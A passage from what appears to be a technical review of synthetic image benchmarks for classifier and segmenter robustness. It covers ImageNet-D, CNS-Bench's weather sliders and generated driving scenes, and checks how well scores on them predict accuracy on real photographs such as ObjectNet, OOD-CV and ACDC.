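Out-of-class images cause the same problem in a generated set. Filtering for difficulty can turn a small error rate in the generator into a large one in the test. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified only 4.2 percent of the background pictures, so at most 4.2 percent could pass the filter. If Stable Diffusion drew the wrong object as often as Wiles and colleagues estimated for Imagen (1.45 percent), and all those pictures passed, they would make up at least a third of the pictures sent to human review.

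The human review therefore matters a great deal, and label error rates differed widely between the two other filtered sets that Guo audited. In ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops, 32 percent of the photographs taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. In ImageNet-A, whose creators picked the final photographs by hand, one annotator who could not see the labels found 10 percent of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. Two vision-language models checking the same photographs found errors in only 4 percent, so an automatic check would have missed most of them.

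Two rounds of human checks probably removed most of the ImageNet-D images that showed the wrong object. Guo cautions that the replay can't measure the quality of the published labels, because its pictures and later human checks differed from those used for ImageNet-D. Even if 9 percent of the labels were wrong, that would explain little of a 50-point drop. That error rate would matter more for a strong model, whose score could hardly rise above 91 percent.

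### Ranking ten models

The ranking of the models on ImageNet-D might still be correct. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on both ImageNet-D and ObjectNet but don't report how the two correlate. The correlations below are new calculations from their published accuracies for the seven ImageNet-trained networks and three CLIP models in their main comparison.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
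|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.77% | 27.19% | 10.28% |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.02% | 27.59% | 8.07% |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.99% | 31.86% | 11.85% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 32.34% | 12.64% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67% | 32.70% | 9.27% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 69.20% | 34.37% | 10.98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 34.79% | 12.00% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48% | 42.89% | 21.96% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06% | 43.67% | 21.61% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 54.87% | 21.90% |

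The table lists the models from lowest to highest ObjectNet accuracy. Their ImageNet-D ranks, in that order, are 3, 1, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 10, 8 and 9. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 38, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 38/990, or 0.77. The same calculation for plain ImageNet accuracy gives only 0.19.

Within each of the two model families, ImageNet accuracy predicts the ranking on ObjectNet better than ImageNet-D accuracy does. Among the seven ImageNet-trained networks, ImageNet accuracy has a rank correlation of 1.0 with ObjectNet accuracy, compared with 0.43 for ImageNet-D. ImageNet accuracy also ranks the three CLIP models in the same order as ObjectNet, and ImageNet-D does not. ImageNet-D looks like a much better predictor only when the two families are pooled.

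The CLIP models explain the difference. ResNet-101 and CLIP ViT-B/16 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP scores 22.5 points higher on ObjectNet. It also scores higher on ImageNet-D, at 21.9 percent against 12.6. However, knowing only which models are CLIP would predict the ObjectNet ranking equally well. Ranking the three CLIP models in one tied group above the other seven gives a rank correlation of 0.80 with ObjectNet, slightly higher than ImageNet-D's 0.77.

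ImageNet-D hardly distinguishes the three CLIP models. Their scores fall within 0.35 points of each other, and with 4,835 images, each score has a sampling error of more than a point either way. On ObjectNet, the same models' scores span 12 points.

Ten models are too few to show much. Even if they were independent, a rank correlation of 0.77 would have a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.25 to 0.95. With seven models in random order, a correlation of 0.43 or higher would occur about one time in six. The paper's appendix adds a little evidence with 15 other results, from ten more ImageNet-trained networks and five vision-language models, including the two already mentioned.

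| Models compared | ImageNet-D and ObjectNet | ImageNet and ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in the example | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Seven of those, trained on ImageNet | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| All 20 classifiers | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 17 of those, trained on ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Five vision-language models | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With 20 classifiers, ImageNet-D's advantage over plain accuracy nearly disappears. The value of 0.19 was low largely because three of the ten models in the example were CLIP models. Among ImageNet-trained networks, plain accuracy is still the better predictor, but ImageNet-D also predicts reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.70.

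The five vision-language models are an exception, because ImageNet-D orders them better than ImageNet does. It reverses only one pair, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point. But the sample is only five models, and they had only two answers to choose from.

All of these comparisons use ObjectNet, which doesn't isolate any one attribute, so they can't show whether accuracy on ImageNet-D's texture and material pictures predicts accuracy on real objects with unusual textures or materials.

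### The choice of surrogates

ImageNet-A had earlier applied hard-image mining to real photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used two ResNet-50s as filters. They tried ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. They then limited how often each particular confusion could occur and chose clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on confusions, and 80 were chosen by hand.

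A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2 percent on the resulting 7,500 photographs, although classifiers usually score at least 90 percent on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes. People scored about 90 percent, so the photographs were still recognizable. Other networks of the time did almost as badly. The older VGG16 scored 2.6 percent, which suggests that the filter made the set slightly harder for the architecture it used.

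Later models improved quickly. DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone, reached 28.2 percent. Taori and colleagues compare this with Swag, a filtered test of common sense in language. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59 percent and a human expert 85 percent. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86 percent. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the kinds of models that existed at the time. By that reasoning, the low scores on ImageNet-D may reflect the limits of models from before 2024 more than the difficulty of generated backgrounds.

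The most systematic evidence on the choice of filter comes from text. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four English-language test sets with 18 different models. For each filtering model, they repeatedly trained simple classifiers on its internal features and removed the questions that most classifiers got right. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

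The ranking changed with the filtering model. When the filter used a model's own pretrained network, that model almost always fell, usually by several places, and never rose. Stronger filters also brought the scores closer together. On MNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full test, but none scored above 45 percent after the strongest filter. With scores that close, a few answers can change a model's rank. Human annotators also agreed least on the questions that remained.

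CLIP models not used as surrogates scored well above all the ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-D, even though three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, which would be expected to bias the set against CLIP. The gap between the families is therefore more credible than the raw correlation suggests, and the filter may have narrowed it. The order within the CLIP family is less trustworthy, because CLIP ViT-B/16 is closely related to the two largest surrogates and its lead of 11 to 12 points on ObjectNet disappears on ImageNet-D.

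Some evidence also suggests that the bias is mild. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues report 10.2 percent accuracy for a baseline ResNet-50. This is presumably a different network with the same architecture as the surrogate, since the surrogate itself scores zero. Its score is in the middle of the range for ImageNet-trained networks, so sharing an architecture with a surrogate did not put it at an obvious disadvantage.

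LLaVA's results are harder to interpret because the evidence of bias from the surrogates is mixed. LLaVA processes pictures with CLIP ViT-L/14, and the only wrong option it was given was the one CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highest. It scored 22 points below MiniGPT-4 on ImageNet-D but less than two points below it on ObjectNet, which suggests such bias. However, LLaVA-1.5 did as well as MiniGPT-4, even though it uses the higher-resolution version of the same network, which was also a surrogate.

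A developer could test for this bias by filtering the same pool several times with different sets of surrogates and comparing the resulting rankings. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of surrogates but report only that accuracy fell, not whether the ranking of a larger group of models changed.

### Improving the score

Zhang and colleagues also tested four training methods that make a ResNet-50 more robust to ImageNet-C's corruptions, including DeepAugment, AugMix and training on stylized images. The methods cut the corruption error score by 3 to 11 points, but none improved accuracy on ImageNet-D, which was 8.8 to 10.1 percent with the methods and 10.2 percent without them.

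The researchers conclude that ImageNet-C does not represent real robustness accurately in their setting. However, the experiment compares one synthetic test with another, so it can't show which is closer to real photographs. In the earlier results for DeepAugment with AugMix, the corruption score better predicted performance on ImageNet-R, but the ImageNet-D result was more consistent with ImageNetV2.

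Replacing a standard vision transformer with Swin or ConvNeXt, two newer architectures, raised accuracy on the background pictures but slightly lowered it on textures and materials. Pretraining ConvNeXt on the much larger ImageNet-22K raised accuracy on all three. Taori and colleagues similarly found that extra training data helped on several real shifts.

In the paper's last experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for ten more epochs on ImageNet plus 111,098 of the easy pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly. As a control, they trained it on ImageNet plus the same number of extra ImageNet photographs per class.

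| Extra training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Easy generated pictures | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

The generated pictures raised ObjectNet accuracy by 4.6 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.9. Among the 17 ImageNet-trained networks, ObjectNet accuracy rises by about 0.9 points for each point on ImageNet, so nearly four of the 4.6 points are effective robustness. The control gained 3.3 points on ObjectNet, about as much as expected from its higher ImageNet accuracy.

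This is good evidence that training on generated pictures can improve performance under a real shift, though it comes from a single network. Accuracy rose on both test sets, but the gain on ImageNet-D was 19.3 points, four times the gain on ObjectNet, so ImageNet-D exaggerated the improvement. The network had probably learned to cope with the look of Stable Diffusion's pictures as well as with unusual backgrounds and materials. A developer who trains on generated pictures therefore can't use a test from the same generator to measure how much the model has improved on photographs.

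## Snow and fog in graded strength: CNS-Bench against real photographs

A prompt such as "a backpack in heavy snow" doesn't precisely control how much snow the generator produces. Real snow ranges from a few flakes to a drift that hides the backpack, and a classifier may handle the first but fail on the second. CNS-Bench, a benchmark by Dünkel and colleagues, increases the strength of the weather in steps. Dünkel and colleagues also compared the generated weather with photographs of real weather.

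### Turning up the snow

Dünkel and colleagues generated their pictures with Stable Diffusion, using textual inversion to make the objects look more like ImageNet's. To add snow, they trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. A diffusion model consists largely of big matrices of weights. The adapter leaves these unchanged and adds a correction to them, which takes far fewer numbers to store because it is the product of two thin matrices. During training, the correction learns the difference between what the model does for "goose" and what it does for "goose in heavy snow". The experimenter can then multiply the correction by any number s before adding it:

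θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

Here θ is the original weights and θ_LoRA is the correction. An adapter used this way is called a slider. At s = 0 the goose appears in ordinary weather, and a higher s should add more snow.

All pictures in a series start from the same random noise, and the adapter is off for the first quarter of the steps, when the model determines the composition. The goose therefore keeps roughly the same place and pose while the scene around it turns white.

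CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and plush toy, and six are weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). Each slider handles one class and one shift, so the benchmark needed 1,400 sliders and about 2,000 hours of GPU time. Each picture comes in an unshifted version and at five strengths from 0.5 to 2.5. Of the 420,000 generated images, 192,168 passed a filter, and Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on those.

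A series of this kind also gives each picture a failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong:

failure point = min{ s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

where X(s) is the picture at strength s, f the classifier and c the correct class. Under snow, failures built up gradually. Under the cartoon style, many came suddenly at 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have started answering "comic book", which is an ImageNet class, and that is hardly a mistake.

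The slider's number does not correspond to a physical quantity such as visibility in metres. When Dünkel and colleagues raised it by 0.5, the pictures matched the requested shift more closely, as measured by CLIP, in only 73 percent of cases. They also asked people whether the shift was clearly visible. The last column below is a new calculation, which assumes that pictures without a clear shift do not lower the classifier's accuracy.

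| Strength | Shift clearly visible | ResNet-50's accuracy drop, all shifts | Drop on pictures with a clear shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 1.5 | 49% | 6 points | 12 points |
| 2.0 | 76% | 11 points | 14 points |
| 2.5 | 84% | 18 points | 21 points |

As snow strength rises from 1.0 to 2.5, the overall accuracy drop grows ninefold, but the drop on pictures with a clear shift grows only about two and a half times. Much of the smooth decline may therefore come from snow becoming visible in more pictures, and less from the snow getting deeper.

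### One ResNet-50 in real and generated weather

For real weather, Dünkel and colleagues used photographs from *OOD-CV*. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected these by searching the web for ten kinds of object, such as cars, boats and sofas, in unusual conditions. They sorted the photographs by five nuisances, properties that change the picture but not the label: shape, pose, texture, context and weather.

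Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and made sliders for the same ten classes, with strengths up to 3.0. OOD-CV labels its weather photographs only as "weather", so the researchers used CLIP to sort them into snow, rain and fog.

| Real weather | Photographs | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
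| CLIP could not tell | 129 | 66.7% |
| All | 500 | 68.4% |

On the generated pictures, the same network's accuracy stayed near 95 percent up to a strength of 1.5. It began to fall at 2.0, most of all in fog, but remained higher than on the real photographs at every strength.

The generated score would have greatly overestimated accuracy in bad weather. Fog was the hardest weather in both sets, which is encouraging, but the real set had only 24 fog photographs. The network got 15 of them right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 43 to 79 percent.

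It is less clear whether the generated weather also underestimates the accuracy drop, because the two sets probably have different baselines. The ResNet-50 that Zhao and colleagues trained scored 85.2 percent on ordinary photographs and 69.2 percent on the weather photographs. If the one Dünkel and colleagues trained was similar, as its 68.4 percent suggests, then its accuracy on the generated pictures was already about ten points too high without snow. A fall from 95 to 79 percent on generated snow would then leave accuracy ten points too high, but the drop would match the real one of 16 points.

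### Why the real photographs were harder

Dünkel and colleagues think the photographs contain difficulties besides the weather, such as low image quality, small size and noise. They show examples in which the object is partly hidden or partly out of the frame. But Zhao and colleagues say they manually removed images with more than one nuisance. The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because image quality was not one of the five nuisances that Zhao and colleagues sorted by.

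Leftover nuisances could lower accuracy considerably. In OOD-CV, accuracy fell to 49.8 percent when weather and an unfamiliar pose occurred together. If one in five of the weather photographs also showed an unfamiliar pose, the others would have to average about 74 percent to give the overall 69, and the unfamiliar poses would explain five of the 16 points.

Alternatively, the generated weather may be too mild or too clean. In the main benchmark, raters often couldn't see a clear shift at strength 1.5, which would explain why accuracy stayed flat up to that point. The sliders for OOD-CV's classes seemed to work more reliably, so the snow in those images may have been easier to see. Because the adapter is off in the early steps, the snow is also unlikely to change the composition, for example by burying half the car.

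Paired photographs would separate the two explanations. A researcher could photograph parked cars and bicycles from fixed positions in clear weather and again in snow and fog, keeping pose, size and camera the same. If the network lost about 16 points from the clear photographs to the snowy and foggy ones, the weather itself would account for OOD-CV's drop, and generated weather that lowered accuracy by less would be too mild. A much smaller loss would support Dünkel and colleagues' explanation. People would have to rate the heaviness of the snow in the real and generated images on one scale, so that heavy snow isn't compared with light snow. An easier check would be to shrink, crop and add noise to generated images without snow and measure how much those flaws alone lower accuracy.

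Real test sets can also give conflicting results. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the weather set to 1,282 labelled objects. In the original set, weather caused the largest drop of any nuisance for a ResNet-50 (16.0 points) and context the smallest (6.5). In the enlarged set, the drops were 12.4 points for weather and 18.8 for context. Training on stylized pictures raised accuracy in real weather by 4.4 points in the original set but lowered it by 1.7 in the enlarged one, so no synthetic test could have predicted both results.

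Dünkel and colleagues plot the comparison only for the ResNet-50, although they also trained a vision transformer and a DINOv2 network on the same photographs. With one classifier, the comparison can't show whether generated weather ranks classifiers in the same order as real weather. The enlarged OOD-CV study reports real-weather scores for six classifiers, from 64.7 percent for a small MobileNet to 75.6 percent for a ResNet-50 trained with PixMix, an augmentation method. Those six could be tested on the generated weather, but with so few models, only a rank correlation of about 0.89 or higher would be unlikely to arise by chance.

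For the style shifts, the evidence from real pictures comes from a training experiment. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and their own generated pictures. Accuracy rose from 27.3 to 37.6 percent on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and fell from 80.2 to 78.1 percent on ImageNet. The generated pictures must therefore share something useful with real renditions, but this doesn't show that accuracy on them would rank classifiers in the same order as accuracy on real renditions.

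### What the filter removes

Too strong a shift can erase the object from an image. Dünkel and colleagues had people check images with snow and cartoon-style shifts, using only series whose unshifted image clearly belonged to its class. At a shift strength of 1.0, 98 percent of the images still clearly belonged to their class. The share fell to 84 percent at 2.0 and 71 percent at 2.5.

An unfiltered test would therefore show accuracy falling with strength even for a perfect classifier. At strength 2.5, the lost objects could lower accuracy by up to 29 points, more than the 18 points that the ResNet-50 lost on the filtered benchmark. The actual drop would be smaller, because some of those objects were still partly recognisable. A steady decline would not be good evidence that the snow itself caused the errors, since disappearing objects would produce the same curve.

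Dünkel and colleagues filtered the pictures with four checks instead of the usual CLIP filter. Two checks use CLIP to compare the picture with a caption, which names only the class in one check and both the class and the shift in the other. The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, using image features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They removed a picture if it failed two of the four checks.

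| Filter | Out-of-class images removed | Valid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text matching | 90% | 36% |
| Four checks | 88% | 12% |

An invented example shows how the difference affects a score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures have lost their object, and a classifier gets all of those wrong and 80 percent of the other 900 right. Its accuracy on the unfiltered set is 72 percent. CLIP matching leaves 10 bad pictures and 576 valid ones. If the classifier got 120 of the 324 removed valid pictures wrong, its accuracy rises to 88 percent. The four checks leave 12 bad pictures and 792 valid ones. If the classifier got a similar proportion of the removed valid pictures wrong, its accuracy is 81 percent, close to the true 80. Dünkel and colleagues found the same pattern with a ResNet-50. CLIP filtering made the accuracy drop too small, while their own filter gave a drop close to the one on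 pictures that people had checked.

*Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) supports this with generated training pictures for CIFAR-10. With all three networks used to measure distance, the pictures with high CLIP scores were closer to the typical examples of a class than to the unusual ones, which matter most in a robustness test.

The better filter has biases too. It removes pictures that differ a lot from their unshifted versions, but severe weather should produce such differences. Dünkel and colleagues also kept a series only if the pictures at every strength passed, so that the objects were the same at each strength. Fewer than half of the images remained, all from series in which the object stayed recognisable even at strength 2.5. This probably makes the weather milder. On a real snowy road, a vision system still has to detect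 a car that is almost completely buried, but a generated picture has no car under the snow, so it is right to remove it.

The choice of filter may also favour certain classifiers. The filter relied partly on CLIP and DINOv2, and two large models from those families lost only 5 and 6 points at a strength of 2.5, compared with 13 for ConvNeXt-B. This bias would be the opposite of the one in ImageNet-D, where the filter kept only pictures that its CLIP models misclassified. The filter can't fully explain the smaller losses, though, because the two CLIP models built on ResNets lost 12 and 14 points.

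After filtering, raters found three out-of-class images in a random sample of 300, or 1 percent. The true rate could be nearly 3 percent, and these images are likely to cluster at high strengths. If all three came from the roughly 50 sampled images at strength 2.5, the rate there would be about 6 percent, enough to account for a third of the ResNet-50's drop in accuracy.

Other researchers have also used people to check the labels of generated tests. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 participants, two per image, because automatic validators only check whether an image resembles the training data and can miss a changed label. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) has raters judge label preservation and realism, and separately counts the images they couldn't decide on. This count is useful for images with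 heavy fog, where raters may be unable to tell what is shown.

To audit an automatic filter, people need to check both what it accepted and what it rejected. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) did this with 900 image-description pairs, balanced between accepted and rejected, and people gave the accepted pairs higher scores for how well image and text matched. A check of accepted images alone, such as the one that found 1 percent, can't show whether the filter throws away valid but difficult images.

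### Rankings that change with severity

In the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures at low strength and more at high strength. In the cartoon style, the architectures ranked the same at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues also found that rankings changed with the level of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so rankings that depend on strength aren't limited to generated images.

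The ranking can even change when the results are averaged over all 14 shifts, as their published accuracies show.

| Model | Unshifted | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |

CLIP is the least accurate of the four models at strength 1.0 and the most accurate at 2.5. The filter may have helped CLIP, but a developer's choice of model would still depend on the strength tested. A test at 1.0 would put ConvNeXt ahead by five points, and one at 2.5 would put CLIP ahead by three.

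Which model ranks as more robust also depends on the measure. Dünkel and colleagues rated DeiT3-B as more robust than ConvNeXt-B by relative corruption error, which divides a model's total loss of accuracy by that of AlexNet, an old network. After they corrected for in-distribution accuracy, ConvNeXt was more robust.

In use, a model meets a mixture of strengths. If p(s) is the share of pictures at strength s and A(s) the model's accuracy there, its accuracy in use is

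A = Σ p(s) · A(s)

With equal shares of the four strengths in the table, ConvNeXt averages 86 percent and CLIP 85. If three quarters of the pictures are at strength 2.5 and the rest at 1.0, ConvNeXt gets 82 percent and CLIP 83. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of strengths, but nobody has yet matched the slider's scale to conditions in a real winter.

ImageNet-D and most other prompted tests apply each shift at a single, unmeasured strength. If accuracy on such a test correlates poorly with accuracy on real photographs, the generated snow may be unrealistic, or there may be too much or too little of it. A researcher with sliders that vary the strength could find out which by computing the correlation at each setting. They would then need to confirm the best strength on a second set of photographs, because the highest of five correlations is likely to be partly luck.

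## Driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness

For street scenes, researchers have what the comparison on OOD-CV lacked: a large set of labelled photographs for each kind of weather, and dozens of models that learned from the same fair-weather pictures. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. The usual score starts from each class's intersection over union:

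IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + false alarms + misses)

If a model finds 80 of the 100 pixels that show a rider and labels 20 other pixels "rider", its IoU for riders is 80/120, or 67 percent. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

The models in this section were trained on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in and around Germany. The test set for real shift is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which contains photographs of similar streets in fog, rain and snow and at night. Each has a counterpart taken in normal conditions, which annotators used to identify what the weather or darkness obscured.

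Two studies compared scores on synthetic test sets with scores on ACDC. One used a diffusion model to generate new street scenes, and the other applied simple pixel corruptions to Cityscapes photographs.

### Drawing a street from its label map

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) started with per-pixel labels and generated bad-weather street images to match them, because labelling generated images by hand would be slow.

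The researchers generated test pictures with ControlNet, a trainable copy of part of Stable Diffusion that uses a label map to guide the original model, whose weights stay fixed. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from the Cityscapes training set, given each photograph's label map and an automatically generated caption. To make a test picture, they took a label map from the validation set, added "in fog" or "in night" to its caption, and generated the scene from pure noise. Each picture took about four seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

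The training used no pictures of fog or darkness, though Stable Diffusion's own training data from the web presumably included plenty of both. The method therefore works for any condition with a name, including those with no real test set.

The labels are correct only if the generator follows the label map. If it leaves out a thin pole, a segmenter that correctly predicts no pole there is marked wrong. Snow causes a similar problem, because the map may label an area as road where the image shows only white. ACDC also labels what is under the snow, but unlike the generated set, it marks ambiguous areas.

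### Forty models in real and generated weather

Loiseau and colleagues ran 40 publicly available segmenters on the generated pictures, on ACDC, and on the Indian Driving Dataset (IDD), where the country changes instead of the weather. They also measured how well ordinary Cityscapes scores predicted scores on ACDC and IDD, because a developer already has the Cityscapes scores. The table shows Pearson correlations with mIoU on these two datasets.

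| Test pictures | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL, a larger diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| TSIT, an older generator trained on real bad weather | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |
| Fog added as a pixel corruption | – | – | – | 0.70 | – |
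| Ordinary Cityscapes photographs | below 0.43 | – | – | 0.78 | – |

The night result is the most impressive. Scores on generated night scenes correlated with real night scores more than twice as strongly as ordinary Cityscapes scores did, so the Cityscapes correlation must have been below 0.43. Under the normal assumption used earlier, the generated scenes would rank about 82 percent of model pairs correctly, and ordinary photographs at most 64 percent. When Loiseau and colleagues compared the best model from each of several architectures, the synthetic scores rose fairly steadily with the real night scores, but the Cityscapes scores did not.

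In fog, scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images predicted real performance no better than scores on ordinary photographs did (0.77 against 0.78), and only SDXL images were clearly better. Real fog changes the ranking of the models much less than darkness does, so scores on ordinary photographs are already a good guide.

With 40 independent models, a correlation of 0.85 would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.73 to 0.92, but these models are not independent, since eight of them are versions of one design, SegFormer. The differences between generators at night are therefore negligible, but the rise from 0.71 to 0.93 on India is too large to dismiss. SDXL's size may not be the only cause of that rise, because Loiseau and colleagues also generated its pictures at twice the resolution and tuned its settings by how the pictures looked.

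They found that about 500 generated pictures, which take just over half an hour to compute at four seconds each, were enough for a stable correlation. A developer therefore can't improve a correlation of 0.77 by generating thousands more pictures from the same model, because the remaining error is mostly systematic.

The correlation for mIoU can hide large differences between classes. For cars, the correlation between synthetic and real scores was 0.61 or higher under all five shifts. For riders, it was 0.55 at night, 0.31 in snow and 0.27 in fog. The average over the 19 classes was about 0.63 at night and 0.46 in fog, well below the correlations for mIoU. Some values are probably low because the class rarely appears in the real photographs, as Loiseau and colleagues suggest for buses at night. Still, the mIoU correlation of 0.77 may not be a reliable guide for a team that cares most about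 cyclists.

### Pixel corruptions on the same roads

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues used a method that needs far fewer resources. They applied the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation photographs. They used only the middle of the five strengths because earlier work had found the weakest too mild and the strongest too severe. The original labels stay valid because nothing in the scene moves. For Cityscapes, they list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, from UNet (2015) to recent transformers.

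| Corruption | Real photographs | Correlation of mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The worst score across the 15 corruptions predicted ACDC slightly better than the average did.

Artificial snow looks quite unlike real snow, but it predicted performance in real snow about as well as the diffusion models' snow did. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly. Frost, which blends a photograph of ice over the scene, predicted it better, so a developer who chose a corruption by its name would have chosen the wrong one for fog. With 26 models, the interval for the fog correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be moderate or close to zero.

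### Why fog and night are different

Real fog depends on distance. In the standard optical model, the colour that reaches the camera is

I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

where J is the object's colour in clear air, A the colour of the fog, d the distance and β the fog's density. With β at 0.03 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 74 percent of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 5 percent. The pixel corruption spreads haze over the picture without regard to distance, so it can veil a nearby bumper as heavily as a distant pedestrian. The physics-based simulator in the first table reached a correlation of 0.82. A diffusion model has no explicit formula for fog, but it has probably learned from photographs that distant buildings fade first.

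However, comparing the two studies exaggerates the gap between the methods. Loiseau and colleagues also tested pixel fog on their own 40 models, and its correlation with real fog was 0.70, twice the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found. The different models, the strength of the fog and chance could all have contributed to this difference. On the same 40 models, pixel fog was only a slightly worse predictor than Stable Diffusion 1.5, and both were worse than ordinary photographs.

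At night, the light comes from different places. The sky is black, headlights dazzle and shop windows glow, and a program that shifts every pixel by the same amount can't reproduce this. The standard brightness corruption actually makes the picture lighter, so the correlation of 0.270 shows only that a washed-out daytime street is a poor proxy for night. A fairer test of pixel corruptions would use a low-light corruption, which newer sets include.

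The realism of synthetic images seems to be unrelated to how well they rank models. Loiseau and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance to ACDC, where lower means closer. TSIT's night scenes scored 254, worse than the 237 of unaltered daytime Cityscapes photographs, yet they ranked the models at night nearly as well as the diffusion images did. Among the four kinds of weather generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5, fog had the lowest distance but also the lowest correlation.

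TSIT's results show that distance to real photographs is weak evidence about how a test will rank models, which matters for later work that checks only realism. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) edit existing photographs instead of redrawing them. They show that their method mostly keeps the layout of the street, while that of Loiseau and colleagues can alter it. Their snow, rain and fog were also closer to ACDC, but an older generator did better at night, which they attribute to diffusion models' trouble with light. They conclude, perhaps rightly, that their pictures are a better substitute for real ones than those of earlier synthetic benchmarks.

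Their filter discards regions where a reference segmenter's loss is more than twice, or less than half, the average for the class. This should remove places where the generator did not follow the label map, but it must also remove places where the new weather caused the segmenter's errors, which raises another doubt.

### Raw scores and the ImageNet result

The correlations near 0.85 in both driving studies are for raw mIoU, which also reflects a model's general competence. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between averaged corruptions and ImageNetV2, but they measured effective robustness, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

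For the night scenes, simple algebra shows that general competence can't be the explanation. As before, write r_SR for the correlation between synthetic and real scores and r_RD for the one between real and in-distribution scores. The correlation between synthetic and in-distribution scores is unknown, but whatever its value, the partial correlation cannot fall below

√( (r_SR² − r_RD²) / (1 − r_RD²) )

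as long as r_SR is the larger of the two. With 0.85 and 0.43, the minimum is about 0.81. Generated night scenes therefore contain a lot of information about real night performance that ordinary Cityscapes scores lack. For SDXL's fog, with 0.89 and 0.78, the minimum is about 0.68. For Stable Diffusion 1.5's fog and for pixel fog there is no useful minimum, because ordinary scores predict the real ones better than either does.

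Agnihotri and colleagues do not report how clean Cityscapes scores correlate with ACDC scores, so we can't tell how much of their 0.759 correlation between the corruption average and ACDC would remain after controlling for clean scores. To use invented figures, if clean scores correlated at 0.85 with both, the partial correlation would be only 0.13, lower than what Taori and colleagues found. If clean scores correlated at 0.60 with both, it would be 0.62. The models Agnihotri and colleagues tested range from a small decade-old network to some of the largest available, so general competence probably has a strong effect on the correlation.

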